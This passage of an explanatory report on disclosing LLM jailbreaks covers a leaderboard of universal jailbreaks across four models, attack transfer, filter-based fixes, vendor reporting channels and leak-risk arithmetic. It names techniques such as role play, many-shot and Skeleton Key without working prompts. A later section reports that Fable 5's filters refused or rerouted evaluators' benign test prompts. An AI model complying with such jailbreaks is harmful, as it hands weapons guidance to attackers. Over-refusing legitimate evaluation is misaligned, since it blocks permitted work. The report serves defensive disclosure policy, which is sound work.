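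The team started with 67 techniques, which could be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500. The team ran all 1,500 on each company's model, using harmful requests from five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking.

Testing ran in stages to save money. In each domain, an attack was first tried on eight requests and advanced if it succeeded on at least four. It was then tried on 24 new requests and had to succeed on at least half. Attacks that passed both stages were tried on the domain's full set of 72 requests. An attack that succeeded on at least 54 of these in any one domain met the 75 per cent threshold for a universal jailbreak.

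| Model | Company | Random attacks (of 1,000) | Expert attacks (of 500) | Total | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The true counts may be higher, because in a validation sample the automated graders missed about 24 per cent of the answers that human reviewers judged to be successful jailbreaks.

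The costs are more useful for ranking models than for estimating what an attack would cost. They assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and they depend on how they are calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of an attack on Grok in the hacking domain at $24. The methodology estimates $206 for the same domain, after allowing for near-duplicate attacks and for the trials needed to confirm that an attack is reliable. The announcement also claims that an attack costing $58 drew harmful information from Grok in every domain, but the full results include no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

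For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models on which the team found no universal jailbreaks, the $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit that applies only to the kinds of attack the team tried. The team left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, though it considered them especially effective against robust models. It also did not count attacks that worked on only a few requests, so both models may still have complied with some.

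#### Did the same attacks work on Grok and Gemini?

The *AI Security Leaderboard* reports the totals for each model separately, but not how many attacks were universal on both. That number cannot be calculated from the totals, because the 448 attacks out of 1,500 that worked on Grok could be completely different from the 249 that worked on Gemini.

At least 116 of the 500 expert attacks must have been universal on both models, because 385 were universal on one and 231 on the other, for a total of 616. These attacks may not have been universal in the same domain on both models, since one attack could unlock chemistry on Grok and explosives on Gemini. Among the random attacks, anywhere from none to 18 could have been universal on both.

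If success on Grok were independent of success on Gemini, about 178 of the 500 expert attacks would work on both by chance (500 × 0.77 × 0.462), so an overlap of 116 would not show that the two models share a weakness. The finder of an attack that works on both would have two vendors to warn whatever the cause, but the cause matters when predicting whether a third company's model is exposed.

The results also show that safeguards outside the model can stop an attack from transferring. When the team sent its harmful requests with no jailbreak, Anthropic's API blocked every one before Claude Fable 5 could answer. Google's blocked nearly all of the biology requests and almost none of the others, and SpaceXAI's was also strictest on biology. Biology was the only domain where random search found no universal jailbreak on any model. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks even though OpenAI's API let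 most chemistry requests through, so blocking is not the whole explanation. But when an attack fails on a company's product, a filter may be the reason, and another service that hosts the same model may not use that filter.

### How to measure transfer

To measure transfer, a researcher has to try the same attacks on every model and record each result. The invented example below has six attacks and four vendors.

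| Attack | Vendor A | Vendor B | Vendor C | Vendor D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| 2 | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| 3 | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| 4 | Works | Fails | Works | Fails |
| 5 | Fails | Fails | Works | Fails |
| 6 | Fails | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The transfer rate from A to B is the number of attacks that work on both, divided by the number that work on A. Here it is 3 out of 4, or 75 per cent. The rate from A to C is only 25 per cent, although three attacks work on C, the same number as on B. The rate also depends on direction. All three attacks that work on B also work on A, so the rate from B to A is 100 per cent. No attack works on both B and C.

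Some organisations have the data for a table like this. 0DIN's *llm rankings*, which rates models using attacks found by outside researchers, includes a tool for counting the serious vulnerabilities that two models share. But the result depends on where the attacks come from. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed 8,648 successful attacks from a competition covering 13 models in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* They warned that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, which may have made transfer look more common than it was. They also released 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen and on no closed model. These show that transfer can fail completely, but because they are a selected group, they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

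An ordinary finder has one attack, so they can fill in at most one row of the table. Even that takes many trials, because a model may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. FAR.AI calculated that confirming a 75 per cent success rate takes 103 trials of an attack, so checking vendors B, C and D to that standard would take 309 trials, and filling in all 24 cells would take 2,472.

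One clearly harmful answer is enough to show that a vendor is affected, but showing that a vendor is not affected takes far more trials. If an attack succeeds a fraction p of the time, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. After eight failures, a success rate as high as 31 per cent is still consistent with the results at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After three failures, the figure is 63 per cent. This calculation assumes that the requests are a fair sample and that the trials are independent, which tends to make the finder's evidence look stronger than it is.

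These sums cover only one wording, and adapting an attack to another model can take much longer. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. At 7 hours each, three more models would take a specialist about 21 hours. The institute still broke every system it tested, so a short search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety.

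### What a finder can infer about untested models

The best reason to suspect that an untested model is vulnerable to an attack is that the attack has worked on a well-defended model. Success against a less well-defended model is much weaker evidence. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, but none was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

A shared origin is also a reason to suspect that an attack will transfer, particularly when several firms have built products on the same open-weight model. The finder should test at least one of those products where possible, because further training or added filters can stop an attack. With closed models, the finder often doesn't know what the company trained on and cannot inspect the internal representations. Angell and colleagues' similarity measure is therefore little use to an outsider deciding whether to warn OpenAI, for example,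 about a jailbreak for Gemini.

None of these clues is enough to say that an untested model is vulnerable or that it is safe. A finder can truthfully tell the vendor of an untested model which models the attack worked on and why its own might be affected. If a model resisted the attack, the finder should tell its vendor the version tested, the date, the number of attempts and whether anyone tried to adapt the attack. "Eight attempts failed with the original wording" is more useful to a security team than "not affected", which could persuade it to stop looking.

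## What counts as a fix

Advance notice is most useful to a vendor that can act on it before the attack becomes public. A vendor can respond to a jailbreak in several ways, and people who disagree about whether jailbreaks can be fixed often have different responses in mind.

### Four kinds of fix

The quickest fix is for the vendor to add the reported wording to a list and have its filter reject any message that contains it. New wordings can still get through, as with the 2023 suffixes.

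A vendor can instead block a family of attacks by training a filter on many variations of the reported one, so that the filter recognises the technique when somebody rewords it or uses it for a different request. The model behind the filter doesn't change, so it remains vulnerable to any attack the filter misses.

Retraining changes the model itself so that it refuses requests the jailbreak used to unlock. This is slower and more expensive than updating a filter, and the vendor has to check that the model hasn't become worse at other things. Retraining may also make the attack harder without stopping it. For example, models trained to resist many-shot jailbreaking could still be jailbroken with longer prompts.

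The most complete fix would remove the underlying weakness, so that no version of the attack worked. Nobody has shown how to do this for jailbreaks in general. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust against jailbreaks.

### The argument that jailbreaks need long-term work

Some vendors keep jailbreaks out of their programmes for reporting security flaws. An argument for doing so runs as follows:

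1. A flaw belongs in ordinary disclosure only if the vendor can fix it within an embargo.
2. Jailbreaks need long-term work.
3. Therefore jailbreaks do not belong in ordinary disclosure.

Google (2023) comes closest to making this argument, although it was explaining what it would pay for and never stated the first premise in these words. When it began offering rewards for flaws in its generative AI products, it listed jailbreaks as out of scope and referred people to a separate channel for content problems.

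A year later, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gave three reasons. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person using it, so its effect on users is hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to tell whether two people have reported the same jailbreak. And any model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so fully mitigating them "may be completely infeasible". Google also said that when staff cannot reproduce an AI bug report of any kind, they don't know whether the report is wrong, they have made a mistake, or the behaviour appears only once in a hundred attempts.

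Google opened a dedicated reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025 and again left jailbreaks out. In a statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the company said it did not believe "a Vulnerability Reward Program is the right format" for content problems. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, wrote for Google that people should report such problems through the feedback buttons in its products. The buttons record details, such as the model version, that Google's safety teams need for "long-term, model-wide safety training". Barton-Cooper and Gleave also quote Google as saying fixes require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

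Google said jailbreaks had real negative effects and that it was constantly working on better mitigations. It also said its usual disclosure policy covered AI flaws. Under that policy, it asks for reasonable notice but does not try to control what finders publish.

Google's first two reasons are better arguments against paying for jailbreaks than against accepting reports of them. A company can act on two overlapping reports without deciding who deserves the money. If a jailbreak produces advice on chemical weapons, the likely victims are people outside the user's session. The third reason does concern fixing, but it applies to all possible jailbreaks, and a finder usually reports only one. A software company can patch one memory error without first eliminating all the others in its code.

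The first premise is also too strict if "fix" means a complete fix. Software disclosure does not require one, since FIRST accepts partial fixes and CERT/CC's 45-day deadline applies even if there is no patch. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks also lets assessors raise a jailbreak's severity if it has no near-term mitigation.

The second premise is correct about removing the underlying weakness. Whether it is also correct about blocking a family of attacks depends on how quickly a vendor can build a filter and how well that filter handles variations of those attacks.

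### Filters trained from a few examples

Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's view, arguing that defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence for this. Its researchers came from Anthropic, New York University and MATS, a research programme where Barton-Cooper now works. Staff at Gleave's organisation helped with the computing.

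Peng and colleagues tested defences against six known jailbreak techniques, including many-shot jailbreaking, and gave each defence as few as one successful example per technique. A language model then made 1,000 attempts per technique to imitate the example with other harmful requests. The researchers used these imitations, along with harmless messages, to train a filter that checks the user's message before the model answers. They tested the filter in front of OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Mistral.

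With one example per technique, the best filter cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by an average of 99.6 per cent, and of variants it had not seen by 93.6 per cent. It blocked only slightly more harmless messages than before. A filter trained only on the original examples let about 12 per cent of attacks succeed, compared with 1.3 per cent for one trained on the imitations as well.

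The same experiment shows why blocking particular text is a weaker fix. In another defence, a language model wrote rules that matched patterns in the attacks. These rules also worked well against the original techniques after one example, but did much worse against the variants.

Peng and colleagues designed the variants in advance, so their experiment did not include attackers who probed the new filter and changed their approach. They warned that people who knew how the defence worked might find ways around it. They also thought a quick response might not be enough if a single harmful answer could cause substantial damage.

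*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company, updates a filter that protects its customers' AI systems. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Software then takes about five hours to generate roughly 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples, three hours to check them and six hours to train the filter. The whole process takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the filter needs further training. Doing the work by hand used to take 40 to 90 hours.

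Between April and June 2026, Sangfor dealt with 15 new threats, some jailbreaks and others harmful subjects that the filter had not learned to recognise. The automated process handled 14. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, so staff took over.

The table shows results for three of the jailbreak techniques. Scores run from 0 to 100 and fall when the filter misses harmful messages or blocks harmless ones. The published attacks come from other researchers, and the team did not use them for training.

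| Technique | Customer traffic, before | Customer traffic, after | Published attack, before | Published attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.2 | 74.8 | 94.0 |
| Role play | 84.1 | 97.9 | 82.2 | 97.1 |
| Mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 97.0 | 71.5 | 92.4 |

A filter can score higher without catching many more attacks if it blocks fewer harmless messages. On role play, the old filter already caught 97 per cent of harmful messages, but it also blocked 67 per cent of harmless ones. The update reduced the share of harmless messages blocked to less than 2 per cent and barely changed the share of harmful messages caught.

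Sangfor employees and university researchers ran these tests on the company's own product. The system handles only single messages or single exchanges, so the results are little evidence of how it would perform against jailbreaks that build up over a long conversation. A good score also may not last, because according to *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026), earlier studies that tracked detectors over time found that their performance could fall substantially as attacks changed.

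### The 99 per cent figure for Claude Fable 5

Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government's response led Anthropic to suspend the model on 12 June 2026. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that it had trained a new filter, which blocked that specific technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

The 99 per cent figure is Anthropic's own, and the company had an interest in showing that the model was safe to restore. It did not say how many attempts it had made or how much it had varied the wording. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Their assessment was of the safeguards as a whole and does not confirm the figure.

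Even a 1 per cent failure rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). Monitoring might catch that person first, and Anthropic says any answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help.

Anthropic considered this a mild jailbreak. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration code. The case therefore shows that a vendor can respond to a reported technique within weeks, but not that it could respond as quickly to a universal jailbreak.

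The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, but Anthropic did not say how many. Anthropic's original filters had already disrupted independent testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused some of the evaluators' test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, this happened every time.

These results show that the second premise is wrong about family-level filters for at least some techniques. All three sets of figures come from vendors or researchers who worked with them, and none measures how well a filter holds up against an attacker who keeps adapting. Even so, a vendor that received a good description of a jailbreak could often reduce the danger well within a 45-day embargo.

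### Why one vendor's fix may not suit another

An attack that works on four companies' models could need four different fixes, partly because companies disagree about what to block. Anthropic divides cyber requests into four categories, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. It blocks penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system to find its weaknesses, until it has better ways to give access only to people it trusts. A company that allows this work would have to relabel many of Anthropic's training examples before using them.

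The right boundary also depends on the model. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, but it doesn't aim to block all vulnerability research. Another company's weaker model may not be able to find those vulnerabilities. When Fable 5's filter blocks a request, Anthropic can send it to another of its models, Opus 4.8, so a false alarm inconveniences the user less than a refusal would.

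Biology raises a similar problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that researchers looking for a treatment sometimes need to produce the dangerous compounds that cause the disease. A company with many customers in medical research might accept a different balance between missed attacks and false alarms.

Some fixes also depend on how a particular model works. Certain detectors look for signs of an attack in the model's internal layers, but *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) points out that the most informative layers differ between models, and even between prompts on one model, so another vendor could not simply copy such a detector. Peng and colleagues' tests on models from three companies suggest that a filter that reads only text is easier to reuse, though Ming and colleagues found that filters designed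 mainly for English did poorly on Sangfor's mixture of Chinese and English.

The material used to build a filter is often more useful to other vendors than the filter itself. The most valuable items are probably a description of the technique and a set of examples, which each vendor can expand and label according to its own rules. Harmless messages that resemble the attack are also worth sharing, because a filter trained without them may learn to block every role-playing game or every question about gambling. Vendors can also exchange separate test sets, such as the nine that Sangfor's team has published, so that each can check its own fix.

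These datasets need protection while other vendors are still vulnerable, because an attacker could use the same examples. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent organisation host them securely. Vendors could reduce the risk further by removing the harmful answers, which aren't needed to train a filter that checks only users' messages.

### What a partial fix means for notice

A vendor needs time to confirm a report, train a filter and check that it doesn't block too many harmless requests. A partial fix therefore justifies a short embargo, and the finder can ask the vendor which kind of fix it is preparing and when it expects to release it.

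Once the filter is running, further secrecy still offers some protection against people who might look for gaps in it. That will remain true for as long as the underlying weakness exists, and no vendor expects to remove it. If the finder had to wait for a complete fix, the vendor could keep the matter secret indefinitely and would have little reason to hurry. Where one harmful answer could do great damage, the finder has good reason to withhold the working prompts for longer, but can still tell the public that the flaw exists and what the vendor has done about it.

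## Who should be notified

A vendor can prepare a filter during an embargo only if somebody tells it about the attack. The finder has one obvious company to notify when a jailbreak works on a single company's chatbot, but if it works on several, the list could run from two companies to a few dozen. Each company added to the list makes a leak more likely.

### What makes a vendor affected

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks anyone whose finding affects several AI services to report it separately to "each affected organization", but does not explain how to identify those organizations. A workable definition would count a vendor as affected if the attack works on its model or service, or if there is a specific reason to expect it to work, beyond the fact that the vendor sells a chatbot. For example, the attack may have worked on a better-defended model, or the vendor may have built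 its product on a model on which the attack has already worked.

Longpre and colleagues built a simpler test into FLARE-AI, their reporting form. The finder tags the models that the flaw affects, and the software adds those models' developers to the distribution list. This works for models the finder has tried, but the finder still has to think of any others that might be affected.

Microsoft had to draw up such a list in 2024 for Skeleton Key, a jailbreak that gets a model to ignore its rules over several messages. That April and May, Microsoft got it to work on seven models from six companies: Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* reports that all seven complied fully with requests on subjects including explosives and biological weapons, adding only a warning before the answer. Microsoft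 told the affected vendors before it published the details. Security Boulevard's *Skeleton Key the Latest Jailbreak Threat to AI Models* (2024) covered the announcement that June.

This is a useful precedent because Microsoft warned its direct competitors about an attack it had demonstrated on their models. But it did not say how much notice it gave, what the recipients did, or whether it also told companies whose models it had not tested. Microsoft had already mentioned the technique briefly, under the name Master Key, in a talk at its Build conference, and it is unclear whether the vendors heard about it before that audience did. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to want the problem fixed everywhere, since it sells access to other companies' models through its Azure cloud service.

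### Hard cases

A vendor needs to know exactly where an attack worked. GPT-4 resisted Skeleton Key in most ordinary software, but the attack succeeded when the attacker had the extra control that OpenAI's programming interface allows. A report that said only "GPT-4 is vulnerable" would have led OpenAI's staff to look in the wrong place. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, its version, the way the user reached it and the user's location, because one name such as Claude covers many models, modes and products. Of these details, most reporting forms include only the model's name.

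A similar model that nobody has tested is harder to classify. Microsoft's handling of Crescendo, an earlier jailbreak that also unfolds over several messages, suggests one answer. Microsoft wrote that it had quickly shared its technical findings with other vendors "so they could determine whether they were affected", but it did not say which of them it had already tested. Leaving the test to the vendor makes sense because the vendor can run it cheaply and with permission. An outsider may have neither advantage. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing a model for harmful answers breaks the companies' usage policies.

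A cloud company that hosts another firm's model counts as an affected vendor if it can change the safeguards between the model and the customer. For example, Microsoft's Prompt Shields filters were on by default for models that it ran for customers from its Azure catalogue, so it could block the Skeleton Key attack without waiting for the models' developers. A company that only rents out computers on which customers install their own copies of a model may have no filter to update, in which case the customer should be notified instead.

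A new filter on the developer's own website does not protect customers of another company that hosts the model, and the two companies have separate reporting procedures. Anthropic excludes systems that other companies control from its policy and tells finders to follow those companies' procedures, so a person who jailbreaks Claude through another company's service may need to report it to both companies.

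The developer of an open-weight model is affected by an attack but may not be best able to help, since it cannot change copies already downloaded. Companies that host the model for paying customers can add a filter immediately. There may be hundreds of these hosts, and the finder has no list of them, so the finder can reasonably notify the developer and the largest hosts first and leave the rest until publication. Microsoft reached people it could not contact individually about the Skeleton Key attack by publishing advice for companies that build their own AI systems. It also added the attack to PyRIT, its free tool for testing models, which people who wanted to misuse the attack could also download.

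A vendor with no reporting channel is still affected, because its users and the public face the same danger as they would if it had one. However, a warning to that vendor is less likely to do any good, which matters when the finder weighs the risk of a leak.

The same definition applies to a foreign competitor. Advice on making a chemical weapon is just as dangerous when it comes from a foreign company's model, and CERT/CC's 2025 jailbreak note shows that DeepSeek, a Chinese vendor, took part in coordinated disclosure and sent a reply. The company's government might obtain the attack and use it against everyone else's models. That is a real risk for an attack that gives a large capability gain (what a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what available tools already allow), but it applies to companies in any country, including American ones from the Chinese government's point of view. The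 finder should estimate a higher chance of a leak and perhaps send less detail, but the foreign model is still just as vulnerable. Sanctions law may also restrict whom a finder can deal with. There is little guidance on how companies outside the West would want to receive such a report, partly because the people who design reporting systems have seldom asked them. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they consulted mainly North American and European organisations.

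A government institute that tests AI models cannot change a model's safeguards, so it is not an affected vendor. A finder might still tell one, because it may have experts who can judge whether an answer about a pathogen is dangerous, and a company may find an institute harder to ignore than a stranger. But governments can do more than give advice. Amazon researchers' report on Claude Fable 5 prompted a US government response that led to the model's suspension. Anthropic then spent about two weeks going over the evidence with officials and Amazon. A finder who goes to a government first should expect it to act on its own judgement of the danger, possibly before the vendor has reproduced the attack.

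Governments may also learn more from vendors. Quartz (2026) reported that after the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic promised to give designated government partners expanded early access to future models that materially advance capabilities.

### Four rules for drawing up the list

The most cautious rule is to notify only vendors whose models the finder has seen the attack work on. Microsoft's description of its Skeleton Key notice fits this rule. Under this rule, every recipient gets a report it can reproduce, and nobody learns of the attack without a demonstrated need. But the list then depends on the finder's budget. Someone with access to two chatbots will warn two companies even if the attack works on ten, and the only way to lengthen the list is to run more tests that the companies' terms forbid.

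At the other extreme, the finder could tell every vendor that is plausibly affected. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) lean this way in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They write that an attack on one system will likely succeed on another, so a finder would often ideally report to a dozen or more organisations. The best argument for this is that a vendor warned unnecessarily spends only a few hours testing, while one that isn't warned could leave a dangerous model open to the attack for months.

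But FAR.AI's comparison of four companies' models suggests that the claim about transfer is too general for 2026. "Plausibly" also sets no clear limit, because almost any company with a language model might be vulnerable to almost any jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues also say that reporting to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. FLARE-AI is meant to replace those forms with one, but when they released it in July 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them.

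A third approach gives priority to the vendors with the most users or the most dangerous capabilities. A few notices might then cover most of the possible harm. The two criteria can favor different companies, since a popular chatbot may run on a modest model while a little-known one is better at chemistry. Which criterion matters more depends on the misuse. Fraud does large-scale damage only when many users commit it, but one capable user could be enough to make a chemical weapon. The finder will often have to guess at both usage and capabilities, because companies know far more about them than outsiders do.

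A more serious objection to this approach is that attackers can choose which model to use. If the four largest companies block an attack and a fifth, with a slightly weaker model, is never told about it, a determined attacker only has to find the fifth company's model. Over many disclosures, the practice would also give large companies security information that their smaller competitors lack.

The finder could avoid all these choices by telling only a coordinator. The finder would then write just one report, and the coordinator probably knows whom to contact at each company. However, the coordinator still needs a rule for deciding which vendors to tell. Details of the attack eventually reach just as many vendors, plus the coordinator, whose files could attract attackers. Longpre and colleagues recognised this danger when they designed FLARE-AI, which does not store reports by default. Telling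 only a coordinator works best when the finder has no contacts or has received no answer, and worst when the coordinator is too busy to accept the case.

### The cost of one more recipient

Suppose that each recipient has a 2 per cent chance of leaking the attack during the embargo, and that one recipient's leak has no bearing on another's. The chance that all n recipients keep the secret is 0.98^n, so the chance of at least one leak is:

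1 − 0.98^n

The chance of a leak is about 10 per cent with five recipients and about 33 per cent with twenty. Each new recipient adds less than the one before, because a further leak does no extra damage if the secret is already out. The sixth recipient adds 1.8 percentage points and the twenty-first adds 1.3.

The 2 per cent risk for each recipient and the independence of those risks are both assumptions. If all twenty copies could only leak together, for example through a break-in at a shared mailing list, the total risk would be 2 per cent instead of 33. Real cases probably lie between these extremes. A finder can also reduce the risk from each recipient, for instance by leaving out the harmful answers or asking the vendor to limit how many staff see the report.

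To decide whether to notify another vendor, the finder has to compare the expected harm with the expected benefit. The expected harm is the added chance of a leak multiplied by the damage an early leak would do. The expected benefit is the chance that the vendor's model is vulnerable, multiplied by the chance that the notice leads to a fix in time, multiplied by the harm the fix would prevent.

In this example with invented numbers, a finder has told five vendors about a jailbreak that draws out chemical weapons advice, and is considering telling a sixth. An early leak would do 100 units of harm, and telling any sixth vendor would add 1.8 units of expected harm.

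| Possible sixth recipient | Chance its model is vulnerable | Chance notice leads to a timely fix | Harm the fix would prevent | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large vendor, not tested | 50% | 60% | 10 | 3.0 |
| Cloud host of a model that failed | 90% | 70% | 4 | 2.5 |
| Small vendor that has not answered emails | 80% | 5% | 10 | 0.4 |

Based on these figures, the finder should tell the large vendor and the host but shouldn't send details to the small vendor, even though the small vendor's model is more likely to be vulnerable than the large vendor's. The finder could still ask the small vendor for a security contact without revealing anything about the attack. A reply would raise the chance of a timely fix, so the finder could then redo the calculation.

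Fairly small changes reverse the answer for the large vendor. If its own chance of leaking were 4 per cent, the expected harm from telling it would be 3.6 units, more than the benefit of 3.0. The expected harm would also reach 3.6 if an early leak did 200 units of harm, as it might with a more dangerous attack. And if the chance of a timely fix fell below about 36 per cent, the benefit would no longer outweigh the original expected harm of 1.8. So before sending a vendor anything sensitive, it is worth asking how quickly it can act.

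Other changes favour a longer list. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the attack will become public during the embargo anyway, perhaps because similar jailbreaks are circulating on social media, a leak makes a difference in only the remaining 20 per cent of cases. The expected harm from adding another recipient then falls from 1.8 units to just under 0.4, and telling even the silent vendor becomes marginally worthwhile. If the attack is already public, secrecy has almost no value and the finder should tell every vendor that might be affected. The expected harm also falls as the vendors that already know add filters, because a leak then puts fewer unprotected models at risk.

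The harm that a fix would prevent is the hardest number to estimate, because it depends on what attackers can get from other models. Blocking the Amazon researchers' technique on Fable 5 denied attackers very little, because other models could find the same vulnerabilities. A finder who assesses vendors one by one will miss that the same reasoning can raise the value of the last fix. If every other capable model resists an attack, attackers will turn to the one that remains open, and warning its vendor may prevent more harm than any earlier notice did.

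By this calculation, none of the simple rules is right in all circumstances. If an attack is secret and dangerous, the calculation favours telling the vendors whose models it works on, and adding a vendor whose model hasn't been tested only if there is a specific reason to suspect that model and someone at the vendor can act. If the attack is mild, or others are likely to find it soon, the list can be much longer.

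### Where vendors accept reports in 2026

In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in its chatbots' output, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Two years later, Anthropic and OpenAI both had standing programmes that paid for some jailbreaks. The table shows the reporting routes in the companies' published policies, except for Meta and SpaceXAI, whose entries come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 account.

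| Vendor | Route without joining a private programme | Payment for jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Email for any jailbreak; a separate channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Up to $35,000 for universal jailbreaks on biological threats, by application |
| OpenAI | Public safety bounty, which excludes jailbreaks but allows case-by-case exceptions | Up to $50,000 for universal jailbreaks in biology, by application |
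| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | Excluded from its reward programme for AI flaws |
| Meta | None identified | Excluded |
| SpaceXAI | Email | Excluded |

Anthropic welcomes jailbreak reports by email from anyone under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025. It does the same under the policy for its ordinary bug bounty, revised in May 2026, although that bounty pays nothing for them. These policies contradict part of the complaint by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who wrote that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has "nowhere to safely disclose" a jailbreak for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons directly to developers.

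Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to take legal action over research done in good faith. But its disclosure policy excludes adversarial testing of models, so a finder cannot be sure that either promise covers a jailbreak emailed to the company. Anthropic's two policies also give different addresses for reports, and Longpre and colleagues found that this sort of duplication confuses even experienced researchers. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes.

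A jailbreak that works only for chemical weapons would probably not qualify for either Anthropic's or OpenAI's paid programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the published terms are narrower. Anthropic judges entries on a set of harmful biological questions that it shows only to accepted participants (*Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) uses a predefined biosafety challenge, and in July doubled its top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Before joining either programme, a finder with a transferable attack should check whether the non-disclosure agreement allows them to report it to other vendors.

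OpenAI's public safety bounty might accept such a report. When OpenAI (2026) launched the program in March, it ruled out jailbreaks that produce rude language or facts that are easy to find with a search engine. It said it might reward other flaws if they gave a direct path to user harm and had "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Chemical weapons advice is clearly more serious than rude language, but a jailbreak that produces it would meet the remediation condition only if OpenAI counts training a new filter as a discrete step. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks from its policy on CVE identifiers and refers people to dedicated channels for safety problems.

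Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting tools. One let them mark an answer as offensive or unsafe, or say that the product had taken a harmful action, but sent no acknowledgement and offered no way to follow the report. Another was a legal form that asked why the material was unlawful in the user's country, with a warning that Google might take no action. In its 2024 review of the reward programme, Google said it planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks and other flaws the programme excludes. The grants could help people Google already knows, but not someone it doesn't know who has an urgent finding.

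#### The report to xAI

Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a massively destructive chemical weapon. By his account, he had received only an automated reply when he and Gleave published their essay about ten months later.

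This is one person's account of one report, and somebody at xAI may have read the message and changed a filter without replying. But a finder who gets no reply cannot tell whether publication would still be dangerous, or whether one model is still vulnerable after the other vendors' fixes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that vendors may avoid acknowledging reports for fear of lawsuits, because a written record could later help someone prove negligence. They offer no evidence that this explains xAI's silence, which could also be due to a badly staffed inbox.

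A finder who gets no answer from a company can ask a coordinator to contact it, though the coordinator may get no answer either. The finder can also write directly to an employee who works on safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have had to do this to get attention for their findings, and that most researchers don't have such contacts.

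## The order of notice and the length of secrecy

After choosing which vendors to notify, a finder must decide which to tell first and when to tell the public. These choices determine how long each company's users stay exposed and how long the attack must stay secret.

### Three orders of notice

With simultaneous notice, the finder sends the same report to every affected vendor on the same day and gives them all the same publication date, so no company gets a head start. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to do this and to tell the relevant government bodies at the same time. The drawback is that more people know the secret from the first day, which raises the chance of a leak.

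When notice goes out in order of risk, the finder first tells the vendor whose model could do the most harm and tells the others later. Fewer people know at first, and the finder can correct mistakes in the report before sending it on. But an outsider often can't tell which model is the most dangerous, and the vendors told last may get too little time to respond.

A finder that is itself a vendor has another option, which is to protect its own product and only then tell its competitors.

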